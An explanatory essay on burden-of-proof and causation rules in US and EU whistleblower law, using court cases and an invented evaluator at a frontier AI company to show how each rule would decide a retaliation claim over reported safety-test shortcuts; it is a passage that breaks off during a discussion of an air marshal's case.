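# Burden-of-proof rules in whistleblower law and the reporting of safety concerns at frontier AI companies

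## How a retaliation claim is proved

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish employees for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. An employee who is punished for such a report can bring a retaliation claim, and the main dispute is usually over why the employer acted. Employers seldom admit to retaliating. They cite poor performance, a reorganisation or a broken rule, and sometimes that is the real reason. Burden-of-proof rules determine what each side must prove about the employer's reason, and how convincingly.

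Legislatures and courts use different rules for proving retaliation. Under the pretext test, which comes from US discrimination law, the employee must ultimately prove that the employer's stated reason hides an unlawful one. Most US federal whistleblower statutes instead use the contributing-factor rule. The employee must show that their report played some part in the firing, and the employer must then prove, to a high standard, that it would have fired them anyway. European Union law goes further by reversing the burden, so courts presume retaliation unless the employer proves another reason.

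The choice of burden-of-proof rule matters for staff at frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable AI models, because these employees often see a hazard before anyone outside does. It matters less if the hazard breaks no law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that many of the most serious risks from frontier AI involve no violation of the law.

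### The parts of a claim

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Labor Department, investigates retaliation complaints under 25 federal statutes. All of them share four elements, which OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) lists as protected activity, employer knowledge, adverse action and a nexus, or causal link, between the activity and the action.

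Protected activity is a report or other act that an employer may not legally punish an employee for. It can include telling a manager about a hazard, giving information to a regulator, or refusing unsafe work. Under OSHA's manual for investigators, *CPL 02 03 011*, a good-faith and reasonable belief that the employer was breaking the relevant law is generally enough, even if the employee was mistaken.

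Knowledge means that someone who made or influenced the decision knew of the report, or at least suspected it. Investigators can infer this from the circumstances. For example, if a complaint concerns the only lathe in a plant and one person operates it, management can work out who complained. Investigators might draw a similar inference about an evaluation team of five at an AI company. If a supervisor recommended the firing out of resentment at the report, the law attributes the supervisor's knowledge and motive to the executive who signed the dismissal, even if the executive never heard of the report. Lawyers call this the cat's paw theory.

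An adverse action is a firing, demotion, threat or other harm that might dissuade a reasonable employee from reporting. A transfer to duller work with fewer chances of promotion may also qualify.

The remaining element, the causal link, is the hardest to prove. Occasionally a manager writes down that the report was the reason for the firing. More often the employee has to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as a short gap between the report and the firing, hostile remarks, harsher treatment than colleagues received for the same conduct, or an employer's explanation that keeps changing.

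Statutes also differ in how strong the link between the report and the adverse action must be. Three of the 25 require the report to be a but-for cause, meaning that the adverse action would not have happened without it. Sixteen require only that the report be a contributing factor, which OSHA, following a 1993 appeals court decision, defines as one that "tends to affect in any way the outcome of the decision". The remaining six, all environmental laws, use an intermediate standard called a motivating factor.

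A but-for cause need not be the only cause, or even the main one. The OSHA manual states this correctly but then wrongly describes such a cause as "independently sufficient". A but-for cause must be necessary but need not be sufficient. If a manager would tolerate a critic or a rule-breaker but fires an employee who is both, the criticism is a but-for cause of the firing, even though it would not have been enough by itself.

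### Producing evidence and persuading

The term "burden of proof" is ambiguous because it covers two duties, which the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The burden of production is the duty to present evidence at a given point in the case. The burden of persuasion determines which party loses if the evidence is closely balanced.

An employer with only a burden of production has to offer evidence of a lawful reason for the firing. It does not have to convince anyone that this was the real reason, as it would under a burden of persuasion.

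The history of *Schaffer*, a dispute over a school district's plan for a disabled child, comes close to a controlled experiment on the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The administrative judge who heard the dispute found the evidence close, placed the burden on the parents, and ruled for the district. A federal court then decided that the burden belonged to the district. The same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents.

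If shifting the burden of proof only decides exact ties, it will change the outcome of few cases. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Schaffer* that the evidence is exactly balanced in very few cases.

The Court put the burden back on the parents because the party seeking relief bears the burden of persuasion by default. That default governs claims under Title VII, the main US employment discrimination statute, and the Court said that decisions placing the whole burden on the other side from the outset are "extremely rare". The Labor Department tried a smaller departure for certain benefits claims by miners and harbour workers. Under its "true doubt" rule, the claimant won whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. The Court struck down the rule in *Greenwich Collieries* (1994), and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the Court, described it as a shift in the burden of persuasion.

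Employers hold the records and know their own reasons, which is a decent argument for shifting the burden of proof to them, but American courts have not found it sufficient. The parents in *Schaffer* made a similar argument and lost, in part because the statute already gave them ways to get the school's information. Workers claiming overtime pay tried again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). The Court replied that employers have most of the advantages in discrimination cases too, and the ordinary standard of proof still applies there. American employees therefore generally need legislation to get a more favorable rule.

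### How strong the proof must be

The law determines which party must prove a point and how convincing the proof must be. The usual standard in American civil cases is preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *E.M.D. Sales* that this standard is appealing because both parties share the risk of a mistaken verdict roughly equally.

Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard than "more likely than not" and a lower one than the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt". OSHA describes it as "highly probable or reasonably certain". Courts apply it in civil cases mainly where a statute or the Constitution requires it. In *E.M.D. Sales*, the Supreme Court cited a whistleblower provision as one example of such a statute.

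The contributing-factor rule applies a different standard of proof to each side. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a fired financial analyst had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that reporting contributed to the firing. The bank then had to prove the same-action defence, that it would have fired the analyst even without the report, by clear and convincing evidence. The six environmental statutes give employers a similar defence but require only a preponderance, which is much easier to meet.

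### Whether the law covers the report at all

All of this concerns the reason for the firing. Whether a whistleblower law covers the employee, the concern and the recipient of the report is a separate question. If the law does not cover the report, a light burden of proof does not help the employee, because the claim fails at the first element, before the reason for the firing is considered. People often confuse the two questions when they call a law strong because it puts a light burden on the employee.

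In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) assess burden of proof and coverage separately for a federal bill of that name, which was still before Congress in the summer of 2026. They rate the bill's burden of proof as best practice because it adopts the contributing-factor rule. They also find that the bill leaves out researchers at independent organisations who test a company's models under a partnership, because those researchers are neither employees nor contractors of the company. If the company punished such a researcher for raising an alarm, the researcher could not rely on the bill's generous causation rule.

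For employees inside the companies, the more common gap in protection concerns what they report. Sayidali and colleagues describe a patchwork in which private-sector federal laws mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of legal violations. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger", a phrase that lets some laws cover warnings about hazards that break no law, but the Act applies only to government employees. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, protects warnings of danger only when the danger involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

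The reasonable-belief standard helps employees less than it seems to under a statute that protects only reports of legal violations. It covers an employee who reasonably but wrongly thinks the company is breaking the law, but not a better-informed colleague who reports the same conduct knowing that no law forbids it.

### An invented case

Suppose an evaluator at a frontier AI company tests models for dangerous abilities before release. The company cuts the tests short to meet a launch date, which breaks no law because no law requires the tests. She reports this to the head of safety. Six weeks later the company fires her for sending an internal file to an outside tester, against company rules. She did send the file, but the manager who fired her was also angry about the report, and both the file and the report influenced the decision.

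Under a statute that protects only reports of violations, she would lose even if the dismissal letter gave her report as the reason. The rest of this example therefore assumes a statute that covers warnings of substantial and specific danger, and that her report qualifies, which a company would certainly contest. It also assumes that sending the file was not itself protected activity, since an outside tester is not among the recipients the statute lists.

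Her manager knew of the report, and firing is an adverse action. The gap of six weeks between them is short, which helps her case. The file weakens it, because timing is weaker evidence when something that happened between the report and the firing could have justified the firing on its own. The burden-of-proof rule that applies determines what each side must now prove.

| Rule | What the evaluator must prove | What the company must prove | Who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced |
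|---|---|---|---|
| Pretext test | That the stated reason hides retaliation, and that without the report she would have kept her job despite the file | Nothing; it need only produce evidence of a lawful reason | The evaluator |
| Contributing-factor rule | That the report played some part in the firing | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her for the file alone | The evaluator, on whether the report played a part; the company, on whether it would have fired her anyway |
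| Reversed burden | That she made the report and that the company fired her | That it had duly justified grounds | The company |

The pretext test is hard for her to meet because the company's reason is true. She can still win, but she needs evidence such as proof that colleagues who sent files outside received only a warning. Under the contributing-factor rule, a true reason does not end the case because, as OSHA notes, it may be "only one of the reasons". Both motives were present, so she meets her burden, and the next question is what the company would have done with an otherwise identical employee who sent the file but never reported anything.

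If the judge, after hearing all the evidence, thinks it 60 per cent likely that the company would have fired her for the file alone, she loses under the pretext test, because the report probably made no difference to the outcome. She would also lose if the company had to prove its same-action defence only by a preponderance of the evidence. But she wins under the contributing-factor rule, because 60 per cent is not "highly probable". At 40 per cent she wins under either rule, and at 95 per cent she loses under either. The contributing-factor rule therefore changes the outcome only when the probability is at least 50 per cent but short of "highly probable", a threshold for which lawyers have no agreed figure. Within that range, she wins the exact ties because the company bears the burden of persuasion, and the remaining cases because it must meet a higher standard of proof.

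The reversed burden is harder to place on this scale. Article 21(5) of the EU Whistleblower Directive, in the chapter *Protection Measures* (2020), requires the employee to establish only that she made a report and suffered a detriment, not that her manager knew of the report. The employer must then prove that the measure rested on "duly justified grounds", but the article sets no standard of proof and no rule for cases with two motives. A company could argue that leaking a file is a duly justified ground whatever the manager's other motives. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Burden of proof for whistleblower claims must be fully reversed* warns that this wording encourages employers to look for sham justifications. It relies instead on recital 93 in the Directive's preamble, under which the employer must show that its action was "not linked in any way" to the report. On that reading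 the evaluator wins even at 95 per cent, because the report was one of the motives. On the looser reading she may do worse than under the American contributing-factor rule, even though the presumption is in her favour.

In practice, changing the burden of proof may barely alter who wins if few disputes are close enough for the rule to decide them, or if most claims settle early or fail because the law doesn't cover them. Even if the change does alter who wins, it is still unclear whether it would make an evaluator who has noticed the shortened tests, and has not yet told anyone, more likely to report them.

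## The pretext test in discrimination law and New York's whistleblower law

The pretext test disadvantages the hypothetical evaluator because she criticised her employer and broke one of its rules. The worker in the case that established the test had done much the same.

Green, the plaintiff in the U.S. Supreme Court case *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), was a Black mechanic and laboratory technician laid off by an aircraft maker in St. Louis in 1964. He believed the layoff was racially motivated, complained to several government bodies and joined public protests. At one protest, the "stall-in", drivers planned to block the five main roads to the plant with their cars during the morning rush. Police arrested Green, who pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic. The next summer the company advertised for mechanics and Green applied. It rejected him, citing the stall-in and a later protest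 at which someone had chained shut the door of an office building.

Lower courts ruled that an illegal protest was not protected activity, and Green did not contest that. But he had also protested lawfully, and he said the company had rejected him because of his race. The company had a genuine and serious reason to refuse him, but it may also have had an unlawful one. The Court set out three steps for finding the real reason.

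### The three steps

First, the employee must establish a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to infer an unlawful motive if the employer offers no explanation. Green did this by showing that he belonged to a racial minority, applied for a job he was qualified to do, and was rejected, and that the company kept looking for applicants with his qualifications. The Court has since called this step "not onerous". In a retaliation claim, the employee instead shows a protected report, an adverse action and some sign of a link between them.

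The employer must then offer a lawful reason. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the employer need only explain its reasons clearly, which is only a burden of production. The Court rejected a lower court's requirements that the employer prove those reasons by a preponderance of the evidence and prove that the people it hired were better qualified than the plaintiff.

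At the third step, the employee must show that the stated reason is a pretext. As the U.S. Supreme Court restated from *Burdine* in *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025), the employee can do this directly, by persuading the court that an unlawful motive more likely drove the decision, or indirectly, by persuading it that the employer's explanation is not believable. Lawyers call this procedure "burden-shifting", which is misleading because only the burden of production shifts, while the burden of persuasion stays with the employee throughout.

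Proof that a company lied about why it dismissed an employee is good evidence of retaliation, since people usually lie about a dismissal to cover something up. But the employee must still persuade the judge or jury that the real reason was the report. The company might have invented a performance problem to hide a different motive, such as a plan to shrink the evaluation team or a manager's personal dislike of the employee.

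### What evidence of pretext looks like

The best evidence of pretext is often how the employer treated other people. In Green's case, the U.S. Supreme Court considered it especially relevant whether the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done things as serious as the stall-in. The company could refuse to employ people who had unlawfully disrupted its business, but only if it applied that standard to everyone. The Court also listed other relevant evidence, including the company's earlier treatment of Green, its reaction to his lawful protests, and statistics on its employment of minorities.

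*Ismael v. Roundtree*, a Georgia case, involved most of the usual evidence in a retaliation claim. Ahmed Ismael, a sheriff's deputy, objected to what he saw as discrimination over his Iraqi origin. According to HRD's *Eleventh Circuit revives deputy’s retaliation case against Richmond County Sheriff*, his employer dismissed him eight days after he complained, citing misuse of a patrol vehicle. Besides the timing, the evidence included inconsistencies in the employer's explanations, departures from its usual procedures, and comparisons with how it had treated other people.

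Some of this evidence may be scarce at an AI company. The evaluator needs colleagues who sent files to outsiders, had not criticised anyone, and kept their jobs. On a team of five there may be none. If such colleagues exist, the company holds the records, and she may learn of them only after she sues.

Employers can also avoid creating evidence of pretext. *The erosion of McDonnell Douglas*, by the law firm Constangy, Brooks, Smith & Prophete, warns its readers, mostly employers, that shifting explanations and departures from policy can undermine an otherwise defensible dismissal. The advice is sensible, but a dishonest employer can follow it as easily as an honest one, by settling on one reason, documenting it and keeping to the disciplinary procedure.

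### But-for cause in retaliation claims

The pretext test is a way of organising evidence. It does not determine how strong the link between the report and the adverse action must be. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question for Title VII retaliation claims in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013).

Naiel Nassar, a doctor of Middle Eastern descent, taught at the university and treated patients at an affiliated hospital. Nassar believed a supervisor, Beth Levine, was biased, and arranged to work for the hospital alone. He then resigned from the university with a letter blaming Levine's harassment. Levine's superior, Gregory Fitz, said the letter had publicly humiliated Levine. He objected to the hospital's job offer, and the hospital withdrew it. Fitz had a lawful ground for objecting, because under an agreement between the two institutions, the hospital was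 supposed to fill such posts from the university's faculty.

The trial judge told the jury that Nassar had to prove only that the university acted "at least in part to retaliate", and the jury found that it had. The judge also told jurors to award nothing for any action that the university proved it would have taken anyway. They decided that the university had not proved this, and awarded about $438,000 in back pay and almost $3.2 million in other compensation. The judge cut the $3.2 million to the statutory limit of $300,000.

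The Supreme Court set the judgment aside by five votes to four and required Nassar to prove that retaliation was a but-for cause. The jury had already rejected what amounts to a same-action defence, but that did not meet this requirement, because the university's failure to prove that it would have objected anyway does not prove that it would not have. If jurors could not tell whether it would have objected, the university would lose under the trial judge's instructions and Nassar would lose under the Supreme Court's rule.

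The majority relied mostly on the statute's wording. Title VII forbids punishing employees "because" they complained, and the Court presumes that such language means but-for cause unless a statute indicates otherwise. In 1991 Congress provided that race, color, religion, sex or national origin need only be "a motivating factor" in a decision, but it left retaliation off the list. An employee who alleges racial discrimination therefore has a lighter burden on causation than one who alleges punishment for complaining about it.

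Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, thought this made little sense because the ban on discrimination depends on people being willing to complain. She quoted an earlier ruling that fear of retaliation is the main reason people stay silent.

*Nassar* interprets Title VII and does not override whistleblower statutes that set their own causation rule. It matters most for statutes that don't specify one. A legislature that wants a standard easier for employees to meet than but-for cause should state it in the text.

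### The case for a demanding test

Employers and the *Nassar* majority defend the strict rule by arguing that a complaint should not protect an employee from being fired for other reasons. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the majority opinion, imagined an employee who knows she is about to be fired for poor performance, makes an unfounded complaint of discrimination, and then calls the dismissal retaliation. The U.S. Supreme Court worried that a looser causation rule would help such an employee and make dubious claims much harder to dismiss before trial. It noted that retaliation claims filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had risen from just over 16,000 in 1997 to more than 31,000 in 2012.

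In its brief in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned that if employees could win by showing mixed motives, employers would settle baseless lawsuits to avoid the cost of trial and would hesitate to make legitimate decisions.

The fairness argument for but-for cause does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. If two employees leak the same confidential file, and one of them has previously criticised the company, it seems odd for the critic to keep a job that the other loses. But-for cause is meant to treat the two alike, leaving employees who complain neither worse nor better off than if they had kept quiet. At an AI company, the file could contain security details or the means of copying a model, and few people would want a past complaint to protect whoever leaked it.

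The fairness argument seems to me the stronger of the two, if only because Kennedy's example is weaker than it looks.

An employer with dated records proving that it decided on the dismissal before the complaint should win under any causation rule, because a complaint cannot contribute to a decision already made. The rise in filings does not show how many of the claims were baseless. Kennedy's point still applies to the cost of defeating a weak claim, which depends largely on whether a judge can end the case before trial.

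### Why so many cases never reach a jury

After the two sides have exchanged evidence, an employer can ask the judge for summary judgment, a ruling that ends the case without a trial. Under the federal rules, the employee should get a trial if there is a genuine dispute about a fact that could affect the outcome, meaning that a reasonable jury could find for either side. The judge is not supposed to decide which side is right at this stage.

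The pretext test tends to favour the employer at this stage. Most employers can supply a lawful reason, usually with documents, so the case depends on the third step. The employee seldom has direct evidence of motive and must persuade the judge that a jury could infer an unlawful one from scattered circumstantial evidence.

Justice Clarence Thomas (2025), in *Hittle v. City of Stockton*, argued that many courts make this harder than the law allows. The Supreme Court designed the test in 1973 for judges who were deciding the whole case, since Title VII plaintiffs had no right to a jury until 1991. *Burdine*, also decided before that change, described the third step as proving pretext by a preponderance of the evidence. An employee facing summary judgment needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in their favour, but judges who apply the *Burdine* wording literally require the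 employee to prove pretext before the case can go to trial.

Ronald Hittle, the fire chief of Stockton, California, was told to attend leadership training and chose a religious programme. An outside investigator hired by the city later counted his attendance at a religious event on city time among his most serious acts of misconduct. The city cited the investigator's findings as its reasons for firing him. The lower courts ruled for the city without a trial because Hittle had not shown enough evidence that those reasons were a pretext. Justice Clarence Thomas thought the evidence was more than likely enough for a trial and wanted the Supreme Court to reconsider the pretext test, but only Justice Neil Gorsuch joined him, and the Court declined the case.

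Three months later the Court decided *Ames*, in which a heterosexual woman said that an Ohio agency had passed her over for a promotion and demoted her because of her sexual orientation. Lower courts had required her, as a member of a majority group, to produce extra evidence at the first step. The justices unanimously rejected that requirement. They assumed, without deciding, that the pretext test applies at summary judgment.

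In a separate opinion in *Ames*, again joined by Gorsuch, Thomas added that the test has no basis in the text of Title VII and fits badly where an employer had both lawful and unlawful motives. He also pointed out that the U.S. Supreme Court has never required lower courts to use the test, so they are free to stop, as many of their judges would like to. In *Hittle*, Thomas had collected more than a dozen complaints about the test, including one from Brett Kavanaugh, who as an appeals judge in 2008 called its first step "a largely unnecessary sideshow".

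The clearest change since then came in *Ismael* in December 2025. The trial court had ruled for the sheriff because Ismael failed to prove that the patrol-vehicle explanation was a pretext. Judge Tjoflat (2025), writing for the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, held that the trial court had confused two different inquiries. Failing to disprove the employer's reason does not end the case, and the trial court must also consider whether all the circumstantial evidence together would let a reasonable jury find retaliation. The Eleventh Circuit calls this body of evidence a "convincing mosaic". In a later ruling, it confirmed that employees can use the three steps or do without them.

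This would help the evaluator, who cannot disprove the company's reason because she did send the file. A judge who treats the third step as a search for a false explanation might reject her case for that reason. Under *Ismael*, she could admit the breach and argue that the company would have overlooked it if she had never reported the shortened tests. But *Ismael* does not bind courts in California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, and *Hittle* came from the appeals court that covers that state.

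The Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to settle the disagreement. It turned down *Huber v. Westar Foods*, which Constangy, Brooks, Smith & Prophete describe as a challenge to courts that make employees disprove the employer's reason too early. Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026) reports that the Court refused another challenge, *Licinio v. New York*, in January 2026, this time without a recorded dissent. The Court declined another request to revisit the test in October 2026, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*.

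Abolishing the test would help whistleblowers less than its critics suggest. More of them would reach a jury, which matters a good deal because the prospect of a trial gives an employer a reason to settle. But at trial the employee would still have the burden of persuasion and, in a Title VII retaliation claim, would have to prove but-for cause. Thomas, who objects that the test neglects mixed motives, voted with the majority in *Nassar*, the case that established this but-for requirement.

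The test has also spread beyond Title VII. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) lists age and disability discrimination, housing, contracts, and retaliation over family and medical leave among the areas where courts use it. When a whistleblower statute sets no burden-of-proof rule of its own, courts can adopt this one.

### New York's section 740

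New York has dealt with the other main obstacle, coverage. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, as amended in 2022, protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so the evaluator would not need to identify a law that her company had broken.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research organisation, compares New York's law favourably with California's on two further points. New York protects contractors as well as employees, which matters in AI because companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). New York's law also covers a risk of significant harm to a single person, whereas the danger provisions of California's SB 53 apply only to catastrophes.

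The evaluator could still have trouble with the words "substantial and specific". Cutting a test short does not itself injure anyone. Any danger would come from the model, and the company could argue that she had reported a gap in its knowledge rather than a specific hazard. Her position would be much stronger if her completed tests had shown, for example, that the model could help someone make a weapon, and the company had cancelled the follow-up. Anyone reporting a skipped safety check would face the same difficulty, and skipped checks are among the lapses that AI lab staff are best placed to notice.

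New York's law has some of the broadest coverage in the country, but that coverage does not settle which causation test applies, and the choice of test would decide her case. A New York court might apply the pretext test and but-for cause to her claim, as a federal court would under Title VII. She would then lose if the company would probably have fired her for the file alone, even though the law plainly protected her report. If the court required only that the report be a motivating factor, she could prove that on the same evidence, and the result would then depend on whether the company had a same-action defence and how strongly it had to prove it.

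Retaliation may be especially hard to prove under a pretext test when the employee reported a lawful danger. An employer's motive for retaliating against someone who reports a crime is easy to understand. But when an employee says that a lawful launch is too risky, the employer may simply disagree about the risk, and can say it fired the employee for poor judgment or for being impossible to work with. Such a reason is hard to prove false, partly because it is hard to separate from the report itself.

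### Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act

Employees who see their concern as a "safety" complaint may look to section 11(c) of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Act, which forbids employers to punish workers for raising workplace health and safety problems. It is one of the three statutes enforced by OSHA that require but-for cause. Employees must complain to the Labor Department, and only the department can sue the employer under section 11(c).

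In any case, the section is a poor fit for most frontier AI concerns because it deals with hazards to people at work. It protects employees such as an engineer who reports dangerous wiring in a data centre. The evaluator is concerned about what a model might do to people outside the company, so her claim would probably fail for lack of coverage before anyone considered why the company fired her.

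## The contributing-factor rule for US government employees

Unlike section 740 and section 11(c), the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 expressly both covers reports of lawful but dangerous conduct and applies the contributing-factor rule. The Act protects only government staff. But as Sayidali and colleagues point out, the strongest AI bill in Congress uses the Act's phrase "substantial and specific danger", and decisions under the Act are the best available guide to how courts would read that phrase in the bill.

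### What Congress changed in 1989

The older test comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). Fred Doyle, an untenured teacher in Ohio, told a radio station about a school memo on how teachers should dress. The school board then declined to renew his contract, citing both the call and obscene gestures he had made to pupils. The U.S. Supreme Court required Doyle to prove that his protected speech was a "substantial" or "motivating" factor in the decision. The board could still win if it proved by a preponderance of the evidence that it would have let him go anyway. The Court did not want an employee to end up better off for having spoken than if he had stayed silent, which is also the fairness argument for but-for cause.

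A year later Congress forbade federal agencies to punish employees "as a reprisal for" reporting wrongdoing. In *Marano v. Department of Justice*, Judge Clevenger (1993) recounts that courts read those words in line with *Mt. Healthy* and required employees to prove that the report was a "significant" or "motivating" factor. An employee whose report had played only a minor part would lose. By 1989 Congress had decided that this "excessively heavy burden" had made the earlier law ineffective. Senator Carl Levin, a sponsor of the new Act, cited surveys showing that the old law had done little to encourage or protect whistleblowers.

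The Act requires only that the report be a contributing factor. Its sponsors supplied the broad definition that OSHA now uses, "tends to affect in any way", and listed the tests they wanted to overrule, including "significant", "motivating" and "substantial". The definition is not in the Act. Miltenberg and Devine, who favour the broad reading, acknowledge in *Brief of Amici Curiae U.S. Senator Ron Wyden, Government Accountability Project* that it comes from the sponsors' speeches and explanatory statements. Judge Clevenger adopted the definition for the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews most federal employment cases.

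### How an employee proves the link

A federal whistleblower usually complains first to the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that investigates retaliation. If the complaint fails, the employee can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member body that hears federal employees' appeals, and then to the courts, without a jury at any stage.

Frederick Marano investigated drug crime for the Drug Enforcement Administration in Albany, New York. In January 1990, he and five of the office's six other agents signed a memorandum accusing two supervisors of misconduct and mismanagement. An inspector confirmed the accusations and recommended transferring both supervisors and Marano, who had been running the office in practice because the supervisors were not. The agency moved all three to New York City, saying it wanted them gone before a new supervisor arrived. It left the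 five other signatories where they were. An administrative judge accepted the agency's explanation and ruled against Marano, finding that the agency had transferred him because of the state of the office rather than because he reported it.

The Federal Circuit reversed. Marano's memorandum had set off the investigation, and its contents had given the agency the reason for the transfer. Clevenger held that the content of a report can be a contributing factor, just as the fact of reporting can, and that an employee need not prove that anyone wanted to retaliate. Marano would probably have lost under the pretext test, since the agency's explanation was apparently honest and his co-signatories kept their posts. Even under the new rule he had won only the first stage, because the agency could still try to prove that it would have transferred him if it had learned about the office some other way.

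This reading helps people who report problems in their own area of work, as safety staff usually do. If an evaluator reports that her team's tests are inadequate, her employer might respond by disbanding the team. Clevenger recognised that an employer sometimes has to reorganise to fix a problem an employee has reported. But he worried that agencies could use such "independent" reasons as a ruse, so he put the burden of proving them on the agency.

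Most employees have no such clear chain of events. In 1989 the sponsors suggested that an employee could prove the link by showing that the official knew of the report and acted soon afterwards, and in 1994 Congress added this knowledge-and-timing test to the Act. The interval must be short enough that a reasonable person could conclude that the report contributed to the decision. The employee does not also have to prove hostile remarks, a changing explanation or that a colleague went unpunished for the same conduct. The evaluator in the invented case, whose manager knew of her report and fired her six weeks later, would probably have met her burden of proof with those two facts.

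Such a light burden is open to the objection Justice Kennedy raised in *Nassar*, that employees facing dismissal will make a report to protect themselves. The Act's sponsors said it would not shield employees from the consequences of their own misconduct merely because they had once blown the whistle. In practice, the same-action defence has to be used to separate those cases from retaliation.

### What the employer must prove

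The agency must prove its same-action defence by clear and convincing evidence. Levin gave two reasons for this high standard. The agency has to meet it only after the employee has proved that the report contributed to the decision, and the agency "controls most of the cards" because it drafts the documents, employs the witnesses and holds the records of how it treated other people. Similar arguments failed in *Schaffer* and *E.M.D. Sales*, but Levin made his to a legislature, which could change the default rule.

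To decide whether an agency has met this burden, the Board weighs three factors from *Carr v. Social Security Administration*, a 1999 Federal Circuit decision:

- the strength of the agency's evidence for its action, judged on what it had at the time
- the existence and strength of any motive to retaliate among the officials involved
- any evidence that the agency takes similar action against comparable employees who are not whistleblowers.

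Teresa Chambers's case shows how an employee can win despite having broken rules. Chambers was chief of the U.S. Park Police, which patrols parks, monuments and parkways around Washington. In late 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staffer that her force had too few officers to keep the public safe. The *Post* published her remarks on 2 December. Her supervisor put her on leave three days later and proposed her removal on 17 December. The Interior Department removed her the following July.

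Three of the department's six misconduct charges against Chambers survived every appeal: disclosing budget deliberations, failing to carry out instructions and going outside the chain of command. But Judge Dyk (2010), in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, pointed out that the last two of these concerned events between March and early September 2003, and that the department did not discipline her for them until she had spoken to the reporter and the staffer. The official who removed her also gave ambiguous testimony about whether he would have done so without a fourth charge, which was based on her remarks to the newspaper.

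The Federal Circuit sent the case back, and the Merit Systems Protection Board cancelled both the leave and the removal in *Teresa C. Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), seven years after Chambers's supervisor put her on leave. The Board found that the department had failed to meet its burden and would have taken no action against her if she had kept quiet.

The third *Carr* factor would matter to the evaluator because her small team may include no comparable colleague. The lack of one weakens her case under the pretext test, but under the federal Act it leaves the employer with one less way to prove that it would have fired her anyway.

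### What counts as a substantial and specific danger

Chambers spent most of those years arguing about whether the Act covered her remarks. The Board at first treated them as a policy disagreement, which it would protect only if the policy's error was "not debatable among reasonable people". Judge Prost (2008), in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, held that this test applies to reports of gross mismanagement, which the Act lists separately from warnings of danger. A warning of danger can qualify even if it also criticises a lawful policy. An AI company could defend almost any decision to release a model as debatable, so a bill that borrows the Act's language would protect far less without this ruling.

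Prost identified three factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific. The first is the likelihood of harm, and a danger that would cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify. The second is timing, because a warning of harm expected soon deserves protection more than one of harm expected in the distant future. These two factors affect whether the danger is specific. The third, the nature of the harm, affects whether it is substantial. Prost also repeated an earlier ruling that the Act does not protect a warning of a danger "only potentially arising in the future".

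A 1978 Senate report illustrated the distinction with two employees. A nuclear engineer who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate has protection, but an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency does too little for the environment does not.

Dyk and the Board later applied the three factors to what Chambers had said:

| Chambers's warning | Protected? | Reason |
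|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers instead of the recommended four | Yes | The harm had already occurred and she identified its cause |
| Drug dealers were returning to smaller parks after officers moved to guard monuments | Yes | The harm had already occurred |
| Officers were ignoring drunk drivers because an arrest would take two of them off the road | Yes | The danger was already present and she identified its cause |
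| Many officers were working 12-hour shifts, and those guarding monuments had few breaks | No | She gave no example of a serious consequence |
| The shortage would "almost surely" cause a death or the destruction of a monument | No | She gave no facts by which to judge the prediction |

The gravest warning on the list got no protection, which suggests that severity cannot make up for thin evidence of likelihood.

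The harm need not have happened yet. Dyk cited the case of a body-armour designer who warned that real mines were far more powerful than the ones the army had told him to design for. The Board protected that warning because it explained why soldiers would probably die. In another case, an employee at an agency that transported nuclear weapons objected to handing safety management to people without the right training, and the complaint was detailed enough to get a hearing. A skipped precaution can also qualify. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Aquino v. Department of Homeland Security* records that an administrative judge found a protected danger in an airport screener's concerns about the removal of queue barriers at a checkpoint.

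### The air marshal's case

Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal, an armed officer who travels undercover on passenger flights. Shortly after a briefing about a possible hijacking plot, he learned that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was taking marshals off certain long-distance flights to save money. He told a television reporter. The TSA abandoned the change, according to SCOTUSblog's *Justices adopt broad view of whistleblower protections in air marshal dispute*, but in 2006 it fired him for disclosing "sensitive security information", which its regulations prohibited.

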